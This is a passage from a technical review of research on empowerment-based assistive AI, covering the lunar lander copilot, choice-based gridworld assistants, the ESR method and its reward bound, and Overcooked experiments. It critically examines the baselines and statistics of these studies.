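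The reviewer who gave the jaywalking example had predicted this problem. As the lander nears its goal, more of the simulated flights end there, so the variance falls and the bonus discourages landing. The authors agreed, and they warn in the published paper that too much emphasis on empowerment can prevent landing. True empowerment would also discourage landing, since a lander on the ground has fewer places to go. As with the goal inside a tunnel, the pilot has to give up empowerment to succeed.

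The best value of c_emp depends on the size of the landing reward, the length of the simulated flights and the units of position, so there is no reason to expect 0.001 to work in another task. Du and colleagues found that value by comparing landing rates, which required them to know the goals. The copilot doesn't need the landing site as an input during a flight, but its designers need a set of representative goals to tune it.

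### Results with simulated pilots

Du and colleagues trained copilots with and without the bonus for 500 episodes, using four simulated pilots. The Laggy and Noisy pilots have the same faults as in 2018. The Noop pilot does nothing, and the Sensor pilot steers towards the flags but never fires the main engine. They tested every copilot with every pilot for 100 episodes and averaged the results over ten repeats with different random seeds.

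| Pilot | No copilot | Copilot without bonus | Copilot with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noop | 0% | 5.9% | 9.7% |
| Laggy | 11.9% | 38.4% | 37.3% |
| Noisy | 11.6% | 8.5% | 30.7% |
| Sensor | 0% | 2.8% | 10.8% |

These landing rates are for each pilot with its best copilot, which may not be the one that trained with that pilot. A pilot that knew the landing site and had none of these faults landed 58.2% of the time without a copilot.

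The bonus made the largest difference for the Noisy pilot, partly because copilots without it lowered this pilot's landing rate. The Noisy pilot landed 11.6% of the time alone and 8.5% of the time with the best copilot that lacked the bonus. In 2018, a copilot without an empowerment bonus had raised the Noisy pilot's landing rate from 15% to 24%. The two experiments are not directly comparable because they differ in training time and in the copilot's memory, but the 2020 baseline may have been unusually weak for this pilot. Measured against 24%, the bonus would have added about 7 percentage points instead of 22.

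The Laggy pilot did no better with the bonus than without it. This is surprising, because a slower, steadier lander should help most when the pilot reacts slowly.

The improvement for the Noop pilot must have a different explanation. This pilot gives no commands, so it can't benefit from more control or indicate where to land. The copilot with the bonus flew better and landed in the right place more often. The bonus may have worked partly as a training aid, since it gives the copilot feedback at every step, while successful landings are rare early in training. Du and colleagues had predicted that their copilot would become useful faster than one without the bonus. Longer training might therefore narrow the gap, but they report results for only one training length.

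### The user study

Du and colleagues recruited 20 people aged 21 to 49. Each person played 25 practice episodes and then 50 with each copilot, without knowing how the two differed. The researchers balanced the order of the copilots so that practice wouldn't favour either one. Both copilots had already trained for 500 episodes with the Laggy pilot and continued to learn while the person played.

In 50 episodes, the participants landed an average of 8.5 times (17%) without the bonus and 16.5 times (33%) with it. The standard deviations were 9 and 7 percentage points, and a paired t-test gave p < 0.0001. If each person's two landing rates were uncorrelated, the 95% confidence interval for the improvement is about 11 to 21 percentage points. The bonus therefore clearly improved the landing rate, at least for these two copilots.

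The study had no condition in which people flew alone, so it can't show whether the copilot without the bonus helped. Du and colleagues write on their project page that this copilot could take too much control and cause a crash by overriding the person's actions. Some of the 16-point difference may come from avoiding this harm, as it did with the Noisy pilot. Later studies of the game did include solo flights. In *To the Noise and Back* (2023), 17 people rated a copilot above unassisted flying on all five qualities they judged. In *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (2024), eight people landed 14% of the time alone and 68.2% with a copilot. That copilot also reduced their autonomy, and they preferred a version designed to intervene more selectively. The game settings differed, so 14% is only a rough guide to how the 2020 participants would have done alone.

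Another NeurIPS reviewer asked whether the copilots learned anything from the human players in so few episodes, and suggested comparing the copilots before and after they played with people. The published paper gives the length of the earlier training but doesn't make that comparison. Participants generally agreed that the copilots improved over time (the average rating was 6.25 out of 7 with the bonus and 5.75 without it), but they may have been noticing their own progress.

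Pretraining on the Laggy pilot makes the result harder to interpret, because the bonus had not helped that pilot in simulation. The human players presumably had weaknesses besides lag. *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026) calls the choice of training pilot a central challenge in designing copilots.

In the survey, participants rated seven statements about each copilot from 1 to 7. Only one difference was significant after correction for multiple tests. Participants agreed more strongly that the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier (6.4 compared with 5.55, corrected p = 0.007). They also rated it higher for leaving them sufficient control (4.7 compared with 3.6), but the p-value rose from 0.025 to 0.175 after correction.

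This only weakly supports the claim that empowerment preserves people's control. Participants' comments suggest that they gained stability but lost some control of the left and right thrusters, and that most of them could work with this. On two other questions, about which copilot they preferred and which made them more successful, the most common answer was 7, the answer most in favor of the copilot with the bonus. But the mean was only 4.9 with a standard deviation of 2, and a simple t-test against the neutral answer of 4 gives p ≈ 0.06. Several participants must have been neutral or preferred the other copilot.

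### What the lander study compared

Both copilots earned a reward for landing at the right site and could observe the pilot's recent actions, so they had the same incentive to work out where the pilot wanted to land. The reviewer who raised the jaywalking problem pointed out that the copilot with the bonus seemed to combine goal-oriented and goal-agnostic assistance, although the paper described such a combination as future work. The reviewer asked why the copilot was rewarded for landing at all if it wasn't a combination.

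The authors replied that the copilot would indeed try to infer the landing site implicitly, but without an explicit set of candidate goals. They said the landing reward was necessary because a copilot optimized only for empowerment can fail to help. For future work, they had in mind combining empowerment with methods that infer goals explicitly.

The lander study therefore compares a hybrid assistant with one that relies on implicit goal inference. It provides good evidence that a small empowerment bonus improved this particular copilot, but it did not include a copilot trained on empowerment alone. The closest was the copilot with a very high c_emp, which hovered.

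It had no explicit goal-inference copilot either, although Reddy and colleagues had already built one for the same game and found that the Laggy pilot did better with it than with raw commands. Explicit inference might have done well here, because the landing sites all lie along the ground and the designers could have given the copilot a correct goal set. In the gridworld, empowerment had its clearest advantage when the goal set was wrong or too large. *Reinforcement Learning for Shared Autonomy Drone Landings* (2022) compared the 2018 copilot with an explicit goal-inference method in simulated drone landings. The two had similar average errors, 0.33 and 0.40 metres, but the study didn't include an empowerment assistant.

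It is also unclear how much the copilot without the bonus was inferring the pilot's goal. In 2018, a copilot trained without any pilot landed successfully in 29% of episodes when paired with the Laggy pilot, compared with 31% for a copilot trained with that pilot. The first copilot could not have learned to infer the landing site from a pilot's commands. Its help must have come mostly from flying steadily, while the override rule let the pilot choose the direction.

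If pilots mostly needed steady flying, a simpler reward than empowerment might have been enough. The 2018 reward already penalised speed and tilt, and players in that study thought the copilot stabilised too much. Du and colleagues say that one advantage of empowerment is that stabilisation emerges without hand-written rules. They don't say whether the 2020 copilot without the empowerment bonus kept the speed and tilt penalties. If it kept them, the bonus added something they did not provide; otherwise the bonus may just have replaced them.

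*Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy* (2020) trained a copilot for a version of Lunar Lander without knowledge of the specific task, and used the same copilot for every pilot. A copilot in this game can therefore help without knowing the pilot's goal and without an empowerment bonus. The user study could have tested whether the bonus helped more than an ordinary penalty on speed and tilt by including a third group whose copilot had only that penalty.

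## Harder gridworlds and a learned estimate of empowerment, 2021 to 2024

Du and colleagues' assistant estimates empowerment by trying random actions in a simulator, so it works only where a simulator already exists. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) designed an assistant that can learn by watching instead. It records how the world changes, estimates how many options another agent has, and tries to increase that number. The agent being helped, which they call the leader, is always a trained program in their experiments.

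Franzmeyer and colleagues argue for this objective on the grounds that having more options helps with most goals. They cite a 2019 proof by Turner and colleagues about a choice between two actions. If the futures that the first action makes possible resemble a subset of those that the second makes possible, the second is better for most reward functions. Franzmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that this is a result about averages. A particular leader may want something that only the narrower set of futures contains.

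### Counting another agent's choices

Franzmeyer and colleagues define three measures of choice:

- Discrete choice is the number of different states that the leader could be in after n steps.
- Entropic choice is the entropy of the leader's state after n steps, so it takes account of how likely each state is.
- Immediate choice is the entropy of the leader's next action. It equals entropic choice for n = 1 if every action leads to a different state.

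All three depend on how the leader actually behaves. Suppose the leader ends up in one of three cells, with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Its discrete choice is 3, which corresponds to 1.58 bits, but its entropic choice is only 0.92 bits. In a deterministic world, entropic choice equals the empowerment formula with the leader's actual behaviour in place of the best possible one, so it is a forerunner of effective empowerment. In a noisy world, it wrongly counts random outcomes as choices, as the variance proxy does.

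The assistant's own movements also add variety to the final state, so an assistant that simply maximised that state's entropy could raise its score by moving unpredictably. Entropic choice therefore treats the assistant's actions as given and measures only the variety that remains. To simplify the calculation, Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the assistant stays still for the next n steps.

Immediate choice takes the least computation of the measures, but it can be misleading. The leader picks better actions more often, so its next action is hardest to predict when its options are all equally good or all equally bad. A leader that takes one of its five actions 96% of the time has an immediate choice of 0.32 bits, or 14% of the maximum, even if that action leads straight to its goal. A leader that can't reach anything it wants might be indifferent between all five actions and score 100%.

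### Doors, apples and pursuers

The simplest experiments use a small grid with a door. In one scenario, the leader wants an apple on the far side of the door, which stays open only while the assistant stands on a switch. In the other, the door is always open and the apple is in a dead end. The assistant only has to keep out of the way, because two agents can't occupy the same cell.

An assistant trained on the leader's reward always succeeded in both scenarios. The choice assistant did too, but only if it looked many steps ahead and gave enough weight to the leader's later choices. With a short look-ahead, it left the door shut when it gave the future little weight. When it gave the future more weight, it stood in the entrance to the dead end and kept the leader out, because a dead end offers few options. Du and colleagues had conceded this problem with their example of a goal inside a tunnel.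 A designer could avoid it here by changing the look-ahead and the weight, but would need some idea of the leader's goals to know which values work.

Franzmeyer and colleagues also tested AvE (Assistance via Empowerment), Du and colleagues' method, with every look-ahead from 1 to 12 steps. The assistant opened the door only with a look-ahead of 2 to 5 steps and kept out of the way only with 1 or 2, so 2 was the only setting that worked in both scenarios. The released AvE code uses 10, which failed in both. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect that AvE's estimate mixes the leader's empowerment with the assistant's own.

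If the 2020 gridworld experiment also used ten steps, its assistant may have owed some of its success to sampling. Ten steps are enough to cross a five-by-five board, so an exact count would have been the same for most arrangements of blocks. Random walks seldom reach distant cells, so the sampled count is still higher for a person with open space nearby.

Franzmeyer and colleagues used a foraging game in which two agents must stand beside an apple at the same time to collect it. They trained a pair of agents, kept one as the leader, and trained a new assistant to increase the leader's immediate choice. The leader earned about as much reward with this assistant as with one trained on the reward itself, and far more than with a random assistant or one that tried to visit as many different states as possible.

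Immediate choice works well in this game because a leader waiting beside an apple strongly prefers to stay there. The assistant can raise the leader's immediate choice by coming to help, which frees the leader to head for other apples. With a cooperative partner instead of a random one, the leader's immediate choice rose from an average of 19% to 55% of the maximum, and its reward rose from 4% to 94% of the normalised scale.

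In a game of tag, three pursuers chase the leader, and three assistants can get in their way. The pursuers caught the leader less often when the assistants had trained on immediate choice than when they had trained on the leader's own reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest this is probably because immediate choice gives the assistants feedback at every step, whereas the leader's reward changes only when a pursuer catches the leader or the leader leaves the area. The empowerment bonus may have helped the lunar-lander copilot in the same way.

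In a smaller experiment without movement, an assistant shared out three kinds of resource between two consumers, each of which wanted only two of the kinds. The consumers' attempts to use a resource failed 34% of the time with a random assistant, 8% with one trained on their preferences, and between 7% and 8% with the choice measures.

These results show that a choice assistant can perform nearly as well as one that knows the leader's reward, but the study's design limits the comparison. In foraging and tag, the researchers computed immediate choice from the leader's policy instead of estimating it from observation. In foraging, that policy came from the leader's estimates of how much reward each action would bring, so the assistant's training signal contained information about reward that an assistant observing an unfamiliar leader would have to learn.

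The study also had no goal-inference assistant. Franzmeyer and colleagues rejected inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring rewards, because it needs demonstrations by an expert. An expert leader's behaviour would depend on how the assistant acts, and the assistant has not yet learned how to act.

### Why random rollouts fail as states multiply

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues tried to make empowerment assistance work in larger environments with a method called Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR). They argue that AvE's random rollouts (simulated trajectories with random actions) stop working in complex environments because the number of possible futures grows exponentially.

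For example, suppose an assistant runs 1,000 rollouts that spread evenly over all reachable states, and estimates empowerment from the number of distinct final states. If the true number of states doubles from 100 to 200, the count rises from 100 to about 199, so the estimate rises by almost exactly the correct 1 bit. If the true number doubles from one million to two million, nearly every rollout ends in a different state both times, so the count stays just under 1,000 and the estimate changes by less than a thousandth of a bit.

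On a five-by-five board, adding blocks quickly produces numbers of this size. In the table below, the blocks are identical and the goal is equally likely to be on any cell except the person's.

| Blocks | Possible positions of the person and the blocks | Chance that randomly placed blocks cover the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6,900 | 8% |
| 5 | 1.1 million | 21% |
| 7 | 8.7 million | 29% |
| 10 | 49 million | 42% |

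But the person can't move the blocks, so with ten on the board they can reach at most 15 cells, which a simple search could count exactly. The large numbers affect AvE only if its rollouts also move the blocks, which would fit the suspicion that AvE mixes the two agents' empowerment. Empowerment is therefore easy to calculate in this gridworld if one knows the rules, though AvE's method of estimating it may fail.

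### How ESR learns its estimate

ESR estimates effective empowerment. It samples future states an average of 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, which is ten steps if γ is 0.9.

Neural networks learn three representations, each of which is a list of numbers (100 of them in the gridworld):

- φ(s, a_R, a_H) describes the current state s, the assistant's action a_R and the person's action a_H.
- φ′(s, a_R) describes the same situation without the person's action.
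- ψ(s⁺) describes a future state s⁺.

The networks learn by matching situations with what happened next. Given a batch of N situations and the N future states that followed them, φ and ψ should have a large inner product (the sum of the products of their entries) for true pairs and a small one for all other pairs. With x_i for the representation of situation i and y_j for that of future state j, training maximises

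Σ_i [ log( exp(x_i · y_i) / Σ_j exp(x_i · y_j) ) + log( exp(x_i · y_i) / Σ_j exp(x_j · y_i) ) ]

The first term rewards picking the right future for each situation, and the second rewards picking the right situation for each future. Together they form a symmetric version of InfoNCE, a standard contrastive loss. For example, in a batch of four, if the true pair has an inner product of 3 and the other three futures have 0, the model gives the true future a probability of e³ / (e³ + 3), or 87%, compared with 25% by chance. ESR trains φ′ and ψ with the same loss.

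After enough training, the inner products approximate two log-ratios:

φ · ψ ≈ log [ P(s⁺ | s, a_R, a_H) / P(s⁺) ] − log C₁

φ′ · ψ ≈ log [ P(s⁺ | s, a_R) / P(s⁺) ] − log C₂

C₁ and C₂ are unknown constants. Subtracting the second line from the first cancels P(s⁺). Apart from a constant, the difference is the logarithm of how much more likely the future state is, given what the person did, than it was before they acted. The average of this logarithm is the mutual information between the person's action and the future state.

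Suppose a person chooses left or right equally often and ends up on the chosen side 80% of the time. The log-ratio is log₂(0.8/0.5) = 0.68 bits when they end up on that side and log₂(0.2/0.5) = −1.32 bits when they don't, which averages to 0.28 bits. If a block closes off the left, the person ends up on the right whatever they choose, so the ratio is always 1 and the average log-ratio is zero. An assistant can earn more reward by moving the block, without knowing which side the person wants.

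The training loop has four steps, which ESR repeats until the assistant's behaviour settles down:

1. The person and the assistant act together, and the program records what happens.
2. The networks update the three representations with the contrastive loss.
3. The program scores each recorded step with the reward r = (φ − φ′) · ψ(s⁺).
4. A reinforcement-learning algorithm updates the assistant's policy to earn more of this reward over time.

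Myers and colleagues say the constants don't affect which policy is best, which is true if all episodes are equally long. But if an episode ends when the person reaches the goal, a constant added at every step can make finishing early more or less attractive, much as the empowerment bonus encouraged the lunar lander to hover.

ESR needs neither a list of goals nor a simulator, but it has to learn by trial and error alongside the person. The training curves run to about 250,000 steps with two blocks and 1.5 million with ten. At one step per second, a real person would have to take part for about 69 hours with two blocks and 417 hours with ten.

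### Results with two to ten blocks

Myers and colleagues tested ESR on the 2020 block-moving task with 2, 5, 7 and 10 blocks, and in the cooking game Overcooked. In the gridworld, they compared it with AvE, a random assistant, the goal-inference baseline from 2020, and reward inference with a method called IQ-Learn. They measured the reward that the simulated person earned, averaged over 20 training runs with different random seeds.

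With two blocks, AvE and ESR reached similar rewards, but AvE got there faster, probably because it can try actions in a simulator while ESR must learn its representations before its reward is useful. With five or more blocks, ESR did significantly better than AvE, which fell below the random assistant. Goal inference and reward inference also failed on every version except the easiest. The paper presents these results only as learning curves, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the differences.

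The paper doesn't explain how AvE could do worse than random moves. Perhaps AvE keeps blocks in harmful places. A random assistant that covers the goal will eventually uncover it, but one that consistently selects the wrong arrangement may leave the goal covered for the rest of the episode. If the estimate includes the blocks' own freedom to move, AvE might leave space around the blocks instead of around the person.

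AvE's look-ahead may also have been unsuitable. Franzmeyer and colleagues found that AvE succeeded or failed depending on its look-ahead, and Myers and colleagues don't report testing different values. The results from Myers and colleagues are strong evidence against AvE as they ran it, but only weak evidence against empowerment assistants in general. An assistant that counted the person's reachable cells exactly and planned several of its own moves ahead might have done well even with ten blocks. They didn't test a choice assistant either, although Franzmeyer and colleagues' method also works without a simulator.

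Two further experiments removed parts of ESR to see how much each one mattered. The first left the assistant's action out of the representations, which made learning harder, particularly on boards with more blocks. Myers and colleagues suggest that including the action removes a source of uncertainty about what happens next. Entropic choice treats the assistant's actions as given for a related reason, so that variety in those actions doesn't count as the person's.

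The other experiment used a greedy assistant, which chose the action that gave the most empowerment at that step and ignored later rewards. It did far worse than the normal version, which used a discount factor of 0.9. On a crowded board, the assistant may have to move one block out of the way before it can move another. The first move may not help the person, so a greedy assistant has no reason to make it.

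Myers and colleagues also tried a simplified reward that avoids randomly sampling future states by assuming that their representations follow a Gaussian distribution, but it worked less well.

### Why goal inference failed

Myers and colleagues don't say which of the 2020 goal sets their goal-inference baseline used or why it failed with more blocks. The baseline could have been too uncertain about the goal or bad at choosing actions.

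The number of possible goals doesn't increase with the number of blocks, so the baseline starts with the same uncertainty on every board. In 2020, the assistant with the large goal set had also done worse with four blocks than with two, although the starting positions differed too. Extra blocks may still make the person's moves weaker evidence of the goal, because a person who has to walk around them takes fewer steps straight towards it, and a person who is completely enclosed can't take any.

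Even so, uncertainty probably isn't the whole explanation, because ESR's policy did well even though it seems to have had less information about the goal. The policy takes only the current state as input, so it has no record of the person's earlier steps unless the state includes one. If the state also leaves out the goal, the policy can't infer from the person's path what they want in a particular episode. This argument would fail if the goal was visible in the state, which ESR's formulation assumes both agents share.

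Planning becomes much harder as blocks are added. If each block can move in four directions, an assistant has up to 8 possible moves with two blocks and 40 with ten. For three moves in a row, that makes up to 512 and 64,000 possible sequences. A baseline that commits to the most likely goal and picks the best next move could easily push a block out of one route and into another. It may also still treat a waiting person as uninformative, as in 2020, which would leave more goals covered as the number of blocks grows.

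If 24 goals were equally likely, a better planner using the same goal posterior would try to keep routes open to as many of them as possible, which is close to what an empowerment assistant does. The poor results therefore probably reflect how this baseline acts under uncertainty more than a weakness of goal inference.

The experiment didn't include an oracle assistant with the same planner, which would have helped to separate the two explanations. If the oracle had also failed with five blocks, the planning would have been at fault. If it had succeeded, the baseline's failure would have come from uncertainty, or from how the planner handled it.

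Reward inference may have failed for a different reason. IQ-Learn learns a value for each action that would explain recorded behaviour. One can then recover a reward by subtracting the discounted value of the next state. If the goal changes between episodes and the model can't observe it, a single reward function has to fit the behaviour of people heading for different places. It could give a little reward to many cells, which wouldn't help the assistant decide where to clear a path.

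### The link between effective empowerment and reward

Myers and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, effective empowerment puts a lower limit on the average reward that a person earns:

√E ≤ (β / e) · J

E is the effective empowerment, J is the person's average reward over all the goals they might have, on a scale from 0 to 1, and e is about 2.72. The result requires four conditions:

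- The person's reward function is equally likely to be any division of a fixed total among the possible states, so no state is a more likely target than another.
- Every state is reachable eventually.
- The person is Boltzmann-rational, which is the exp(β · Q) model of behaviour that goal-inference assistants commonly use.
- The horizon is long enough, meaning that γ is sufficiently close to 1.

The proof first shows that effective empowerment over a very long horizon can't exceed the information a person's actions reveal about their goals. The effects of individual moves fade over time, so the actions carry information about the distant future only through what they reveal about those goals. The proof then bounds this information in terms of the reward the person expects, because a Boltzmann-rational person's actions can reveal much about their goals only if some actions are worth more to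 them than others.

This guarantees a minimum reward, but it doesn't mean that more empowerment always brings more reward. With β = 10, an effective empowerment of 0.01 guarantees an average reward of at least 0.027, and 0.04 guarantees at least 0.054. The assistant with the lower empowerment could still give the person an average reward of 0.6 and the other only 0.3. The guaranteed minimum also falls as β rises, so it is lower for people who make fewer mistakes.

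The long horizon creates another difficulty. The theorem scales rewards to keep their total bounded over any horizon, so a single wasted step reduces the total very little. If γ is 0.9, wasting a step on the way to a goal reduces the total by at most 0.1. A person with β = 10 choosing between a useful step and a wasted one then picks the useful one at most 73% of the time. If γ is 0.99, the reduction is at most 0.01, and they pick the useful step at most 52.5% of the time. As γ approaches 1, the person's actions become almost random and carry hardly any information, so the guaranteed minimum approaches zero.

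The reachability condition leaves out permanent harm. An environment that resets to a random state after each episode satisfies the condition if the reset can produce any state. But a reset after the episode doesn't help a person who can't undo a mistake during it.

The assumption about goals is probably the hardest to satisfy in practice. A state describes the whole environment, so a person in the gridworld would have to care about where the blocks end up as well as their own position. People also often want things that reduce their other options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child and then has fewer choices of holiday destination. They note that the proof can work for other distributions of goals with a correction that favours the states people are more likely to want. But to calculate that correction, a designer would need some of the information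 about goals that ESR is meant to do without.

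## Cooking with a simulated partner in Overcooked, 2024

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* also tests ESR in a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which players run a kitchen together. Both cooks can do the same jobs, so the assistant can help by cooking, fetching things or keeping out of the way. In the block-moving task, by contrast, the person only has to walk to a cell and the assistant only has to clear the way.

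### The kitchen

Carroll, Shah and colleagues built this version of Overcooked for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) to study how well people and trained agents coordinate. Two cooks move around a grid with counters, pots, and dispensers for onions and dishes. They put three onions in a pot, let them cook for 20 time steps, pour the soup into a dish and take it to a serving area. Each soup earns both cooks 20 points. At every step, a cook can move in one of four directions, do nothing, or interact with whatever they are facing, such as by putting an onion in a pot. Carroll and colleagues scored their agents over 400 steps, about a minute of play.

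The cooks easily get in each other's way. If both try to enter the same cell, neither of them moves, according to *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024), a later study of the game. How much this matters depends on the layout. Carroll and colleagues designed five, and Myers and colleagues report results for three of them:

- Cramped Room is a small shared space in which collisions are frequent.
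- Asymmetric Advantages puts the cooks in different positions, so that one is better placed to fill the pots and the other to serve the soup.
- Coordination Ring is a loop. The cooks have to travel between opposite corners without blocking each other.

Carroll and colleagues discarded recorded games in which two people together scored less than one person could alone, so their cut-offs give a rough idea of how well one person can do. Over about 1,200 steps, the cut-offs were 220 points in Cramped Room, 280 in Asymmetric Advantages and 150 in Coordination Ring, or about 73, 93 and 50 points per 400 steps.

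### The simulated cook

The human proxy comes from *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, an earlier paper on predicting human behaviour by Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), who trained it by behaviour cloning. In this method, a neural network learns to predict what a recorded person did in each situation. The recordings were ones that Carroll and colleagues had collected online from pairs of people, with about 16 games of roughly three minutes for each layout. The proxy learned from the part of the data that Laidlaw and Dragan held back for testing. If that was half, as in the 2019 study, each proxy learned from about eight games.

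Cloned cooks sometimes get stuck repeating an action that has no effect, such as walking into the other cook. Carroll and colleagues therefore made their clones take a random action after three steps in the same position, but Laidlaw and Dragan left this rule out. If Myers and colleagues used the proxy unchanged, an assistant that stood in its way could block it for a long time, while one that moved at random would eventually free it, which would make the random assistant a stronger baseline than it sounds.

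The ESR assistant learned by trial and error beside the proxy. Its reward was the learned estimate of the proxy's effective empowerment, with no points for soup. Myers and colleagues compared it with AvE, reward inference and a random assistant, but not with the goal-inference baseline from the gridworld.

The 2024 paper describes the kitchen as a task with image-based observations, but these are probably not ordinary pictures. In both earlier studies, the trained agents received a stack of grids, each marking where one kind of thing was, such as counters or cooks. The ESR network adds the two cooks' actions as further layers, which fits this format. The test has many more possible states than the gridworld, but with grids as input the assistant would not have to learn to recognise objects such as onions.

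ESR seems to have been trained and tested with the same simulated partner, since the description of the experiment mentions no separate test partner. Carroll and colleagues instead trained their main agent with one clone and tested it with another that had learned from different games. They also trained an agent with the test clone and treated its score as a "gold standard", because it had an advantage that no agent would have with a new person. ESR seems to have had the same advantage, although its reward did not include the game's points.

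### The scores

| Layout | ESR | Random | Reward inference | AvE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 91.3 ± 4.1 | 69.3 | 39.2 ± 0.4 | 5.1 ± 1.3 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 ± 5.4 | 59.4 | 60.3 ± 0.3 | 36.7 ± 1.7 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 ± 0.7 | 6.0 | 6.0 ± 0.2 | 5.7 ± 0.9 |

ESR scored highest in every layout. Each soup is worth 20 points, so its lead over the random assistant was equivalent to 1.1 soups per episode in Cramped Room, 0.6 in Asymmetric Advantages, and about one soup every eight episodes in Coordination Ring. The improvement in Coordination Ring was the largest in percentage terms (40%, compared with 32% and 21%), but only because the random assistant scored so low there.

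How certain these differences are depends on the number of training runs. Myers and colleagues report 15 random seeds for Cramped Room and five for Coordination Ring, but they give no number for Asymmetric Advantages and no error for the random assistant. If the ± values are standard errors and we treat the random scores as exact, ESR leads by 5.4 standard errors in Cramped Room, which is convincing with 15 runs, by 3.4 in Coordination Ring (p ≈ 0.03 with five runs), and by 2.4 in Asymmetric Advantages (p ≈ 0.08 if there were five runs, 0.03 if there were 15).

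The paper's text describes two layouts, Cramped Room and Coordination Ring, and summarises the results for "both tasks", but its table includes a third, Asymmetric Advantages. It is unclear where the proxy for this third layout came from, because Laidlaw and Dragan's experiments covered Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination. The results for Asymmetric Advantages deserve the least weight, since the paper gives no seed count for them and doesn't explain the proxy.

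Myers and colleagues also write that AvE performed no better than the random assistant. This is accurate for Coordination Ring, but AvE scored 38% less than the random assistant in Asymmetric Advantages and 93% less in Cramped Room.

### How much help the assistants gave

The experiment had no baseline in which the proxy worked alone or with an assistant that stood still in a corner. Carroll and colleagues' estimates of one person's score when playing alone are a rough substitute. The ESR paper doesn't give the episode length, but episodes were probably not much shorter than 400 steps, because the score in Cramped Room was 91.3 points and a person alone earns only about 37 points in 200 steps.

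Assuming 400 steps per episode, the proxy and the random assistant together earned 69 points in Cramped Room, close to the 73 a person could earn alone. The proxy probably did nearly all the cooking. With ESR as the assistant, the pair earned 91 points, about 25% more than one person could. ESR may have done better than the random assistant partly by colliding with the proxy less often and partly by doing useful work. Testing a motionless assistant would have helped to separate these effects, although even that could block a cook in such a small kitchen.

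In Asymmetric Advantages, the proxy and ESR earned 72 points, less than the 93 estimated for one person. In Coordination Ring they earned 8.4 points, about a sixth of the estimated 50. That is an average of 0.42 soups per episode, so at least 58% of episodes ended without any soup. ESR was the best of the four assistants in this layout, but none of them helped much.

The layout can't be the whole explanation. Carroll and colleagues report that most of their clones, when paired with themselves in this kitchen, did about as well as an average human player. Because the researchers had discarded the weakest games, that suggests a score of at least 50 points per 400 steps. An assistant that only imitated a person might therefore have scored several times higher than ESR, though the clones had the rule that freed them when they got stuck.

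In Cramped Room, the proxy could serve three or four soups per episode beside an assistant that moved at random, but only about one soup every four episodes beside AvE. AvE must have actively prevented the proxy from cooking, most likely by blocking it.

As with the long engine burn in Lunar Lander, random simulated actions would seldom include the sequence needed to cook. If a person next to the onions needs four specific actions to get one into a pot, the chance of producing that sequence at random is 1 in 1,296. AvE would therefore score a kitchen in which the person can cook almost the same as one in which they can only walk around. This explains why AvE wouldn't help with the soup, but not why it got in the way, since an assistant rewarded for the person's room to walk should step aside. Perhaps AvE again mixed the assistant's freedom to move with the person's, as Franzmeyer and colleagues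 suspected in the gridworld.

### Following the person to an empty pot

Myers and colleagues describe a sequence from Coordination Ring in which one pot is nearly full and another is empty. The ESR assistant waits until the proxy puts an onion in the empty pot, then adds one to the same pot. They explain that ESR follows the person's lead because it maximises the impact of the person's actions.

An assistant designed to make soup as soon as possible would have put the onion in the nearly full pot, which presumably held two onions and needed one more to start cooking. By following the proxy, the assistant instead left both pots with two onions and neither cooking. This wastes no onions, since filling both pots takes two more in either case, but it delays the first soup until someone brings another onion. The delay matters because most episodes end with no soup at all.

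Putting two onions in each pot makes sense as a way to increase the person's influence, because their next onion starts whichever pot they choose. If they are equally likely to choose either, their choice carries 1 bit of information about which pot will be cooking. If the assistant had filled the first pot, the person could have added an onion only to the second, which would still have needed one more.

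The length of the look-ahead may also contribute. A soup takes 20 steps to cook. If ESR used γ = 0.9 here, as in its standard gridworld version, only about 12% of the future states it sampled were more than 20 steps ahead. A soup that had just started cooking would then add little to the estimate, even though the person could use it later. The lander copilot that hovered had a similar problem.

Whether the assistant was helpful depends on why the person chose the empty pot. Following was considerate if the person had a plan that needed both of them there, but filling the other pot would have been better if the person hadn't noticed it. The proxy has no plan that anyone could ask about, and the score counts only soup. One sequence also isn't enough to tell how often ESR behaved this way or whether doing so raised its score.

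Assistants can learn to follow a person's lead without an empowerment objective. Carroll and colleagues trained an agent to maximize the soup score with a cloned partner. In the same kitchen, it tended to adapt to the human's choice of route when it carried onions, but when it carried a plate to collect a soup, it took the shorter path even with a person in the way. The score gave it a reason to lead in some situations and follow in others. ESR's reward has no term for soup, so an ESR assistant leads only if doing so increases the person's influence.

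### A weak reward-inference baseline

Reward inference never clearly beat the random assistant. It was about one point ahead in Asymmetric Advantages, or one extra soup every 20 episodes, level in Coordination Ring, and 30 points behind in Cramped Room. An assistant that had recovered roughly the right reward and learned to act on it should have clearly beaten random movement in at least one layout.

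The reward was easy to guess because both cooks want to serve as much onion soup as possible. The 2019 version of the game has only one recipe, and *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring as onion-only. A designer could therefore specify a goal set with one entry, leaving nothing to infer about the final goal. An assistant with that goal set could train directly on the soup score alongside the proxy, like Carroll and colleagues' gold standard.

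Laidlaw and Dragan's results suggest why the baseline might have failed anyway. They tested whether the usual noisily rational model, given the correct reward, could predict real people's moves in the kitchen. It did no better than chance in any of their three layouts. They argue that a model that can't explain behaviour when the reward is known can't recover the reward from that behaviour either. IQ-Learn, the reward-inference method that Myers and colleagues cite, is based on a similar model.

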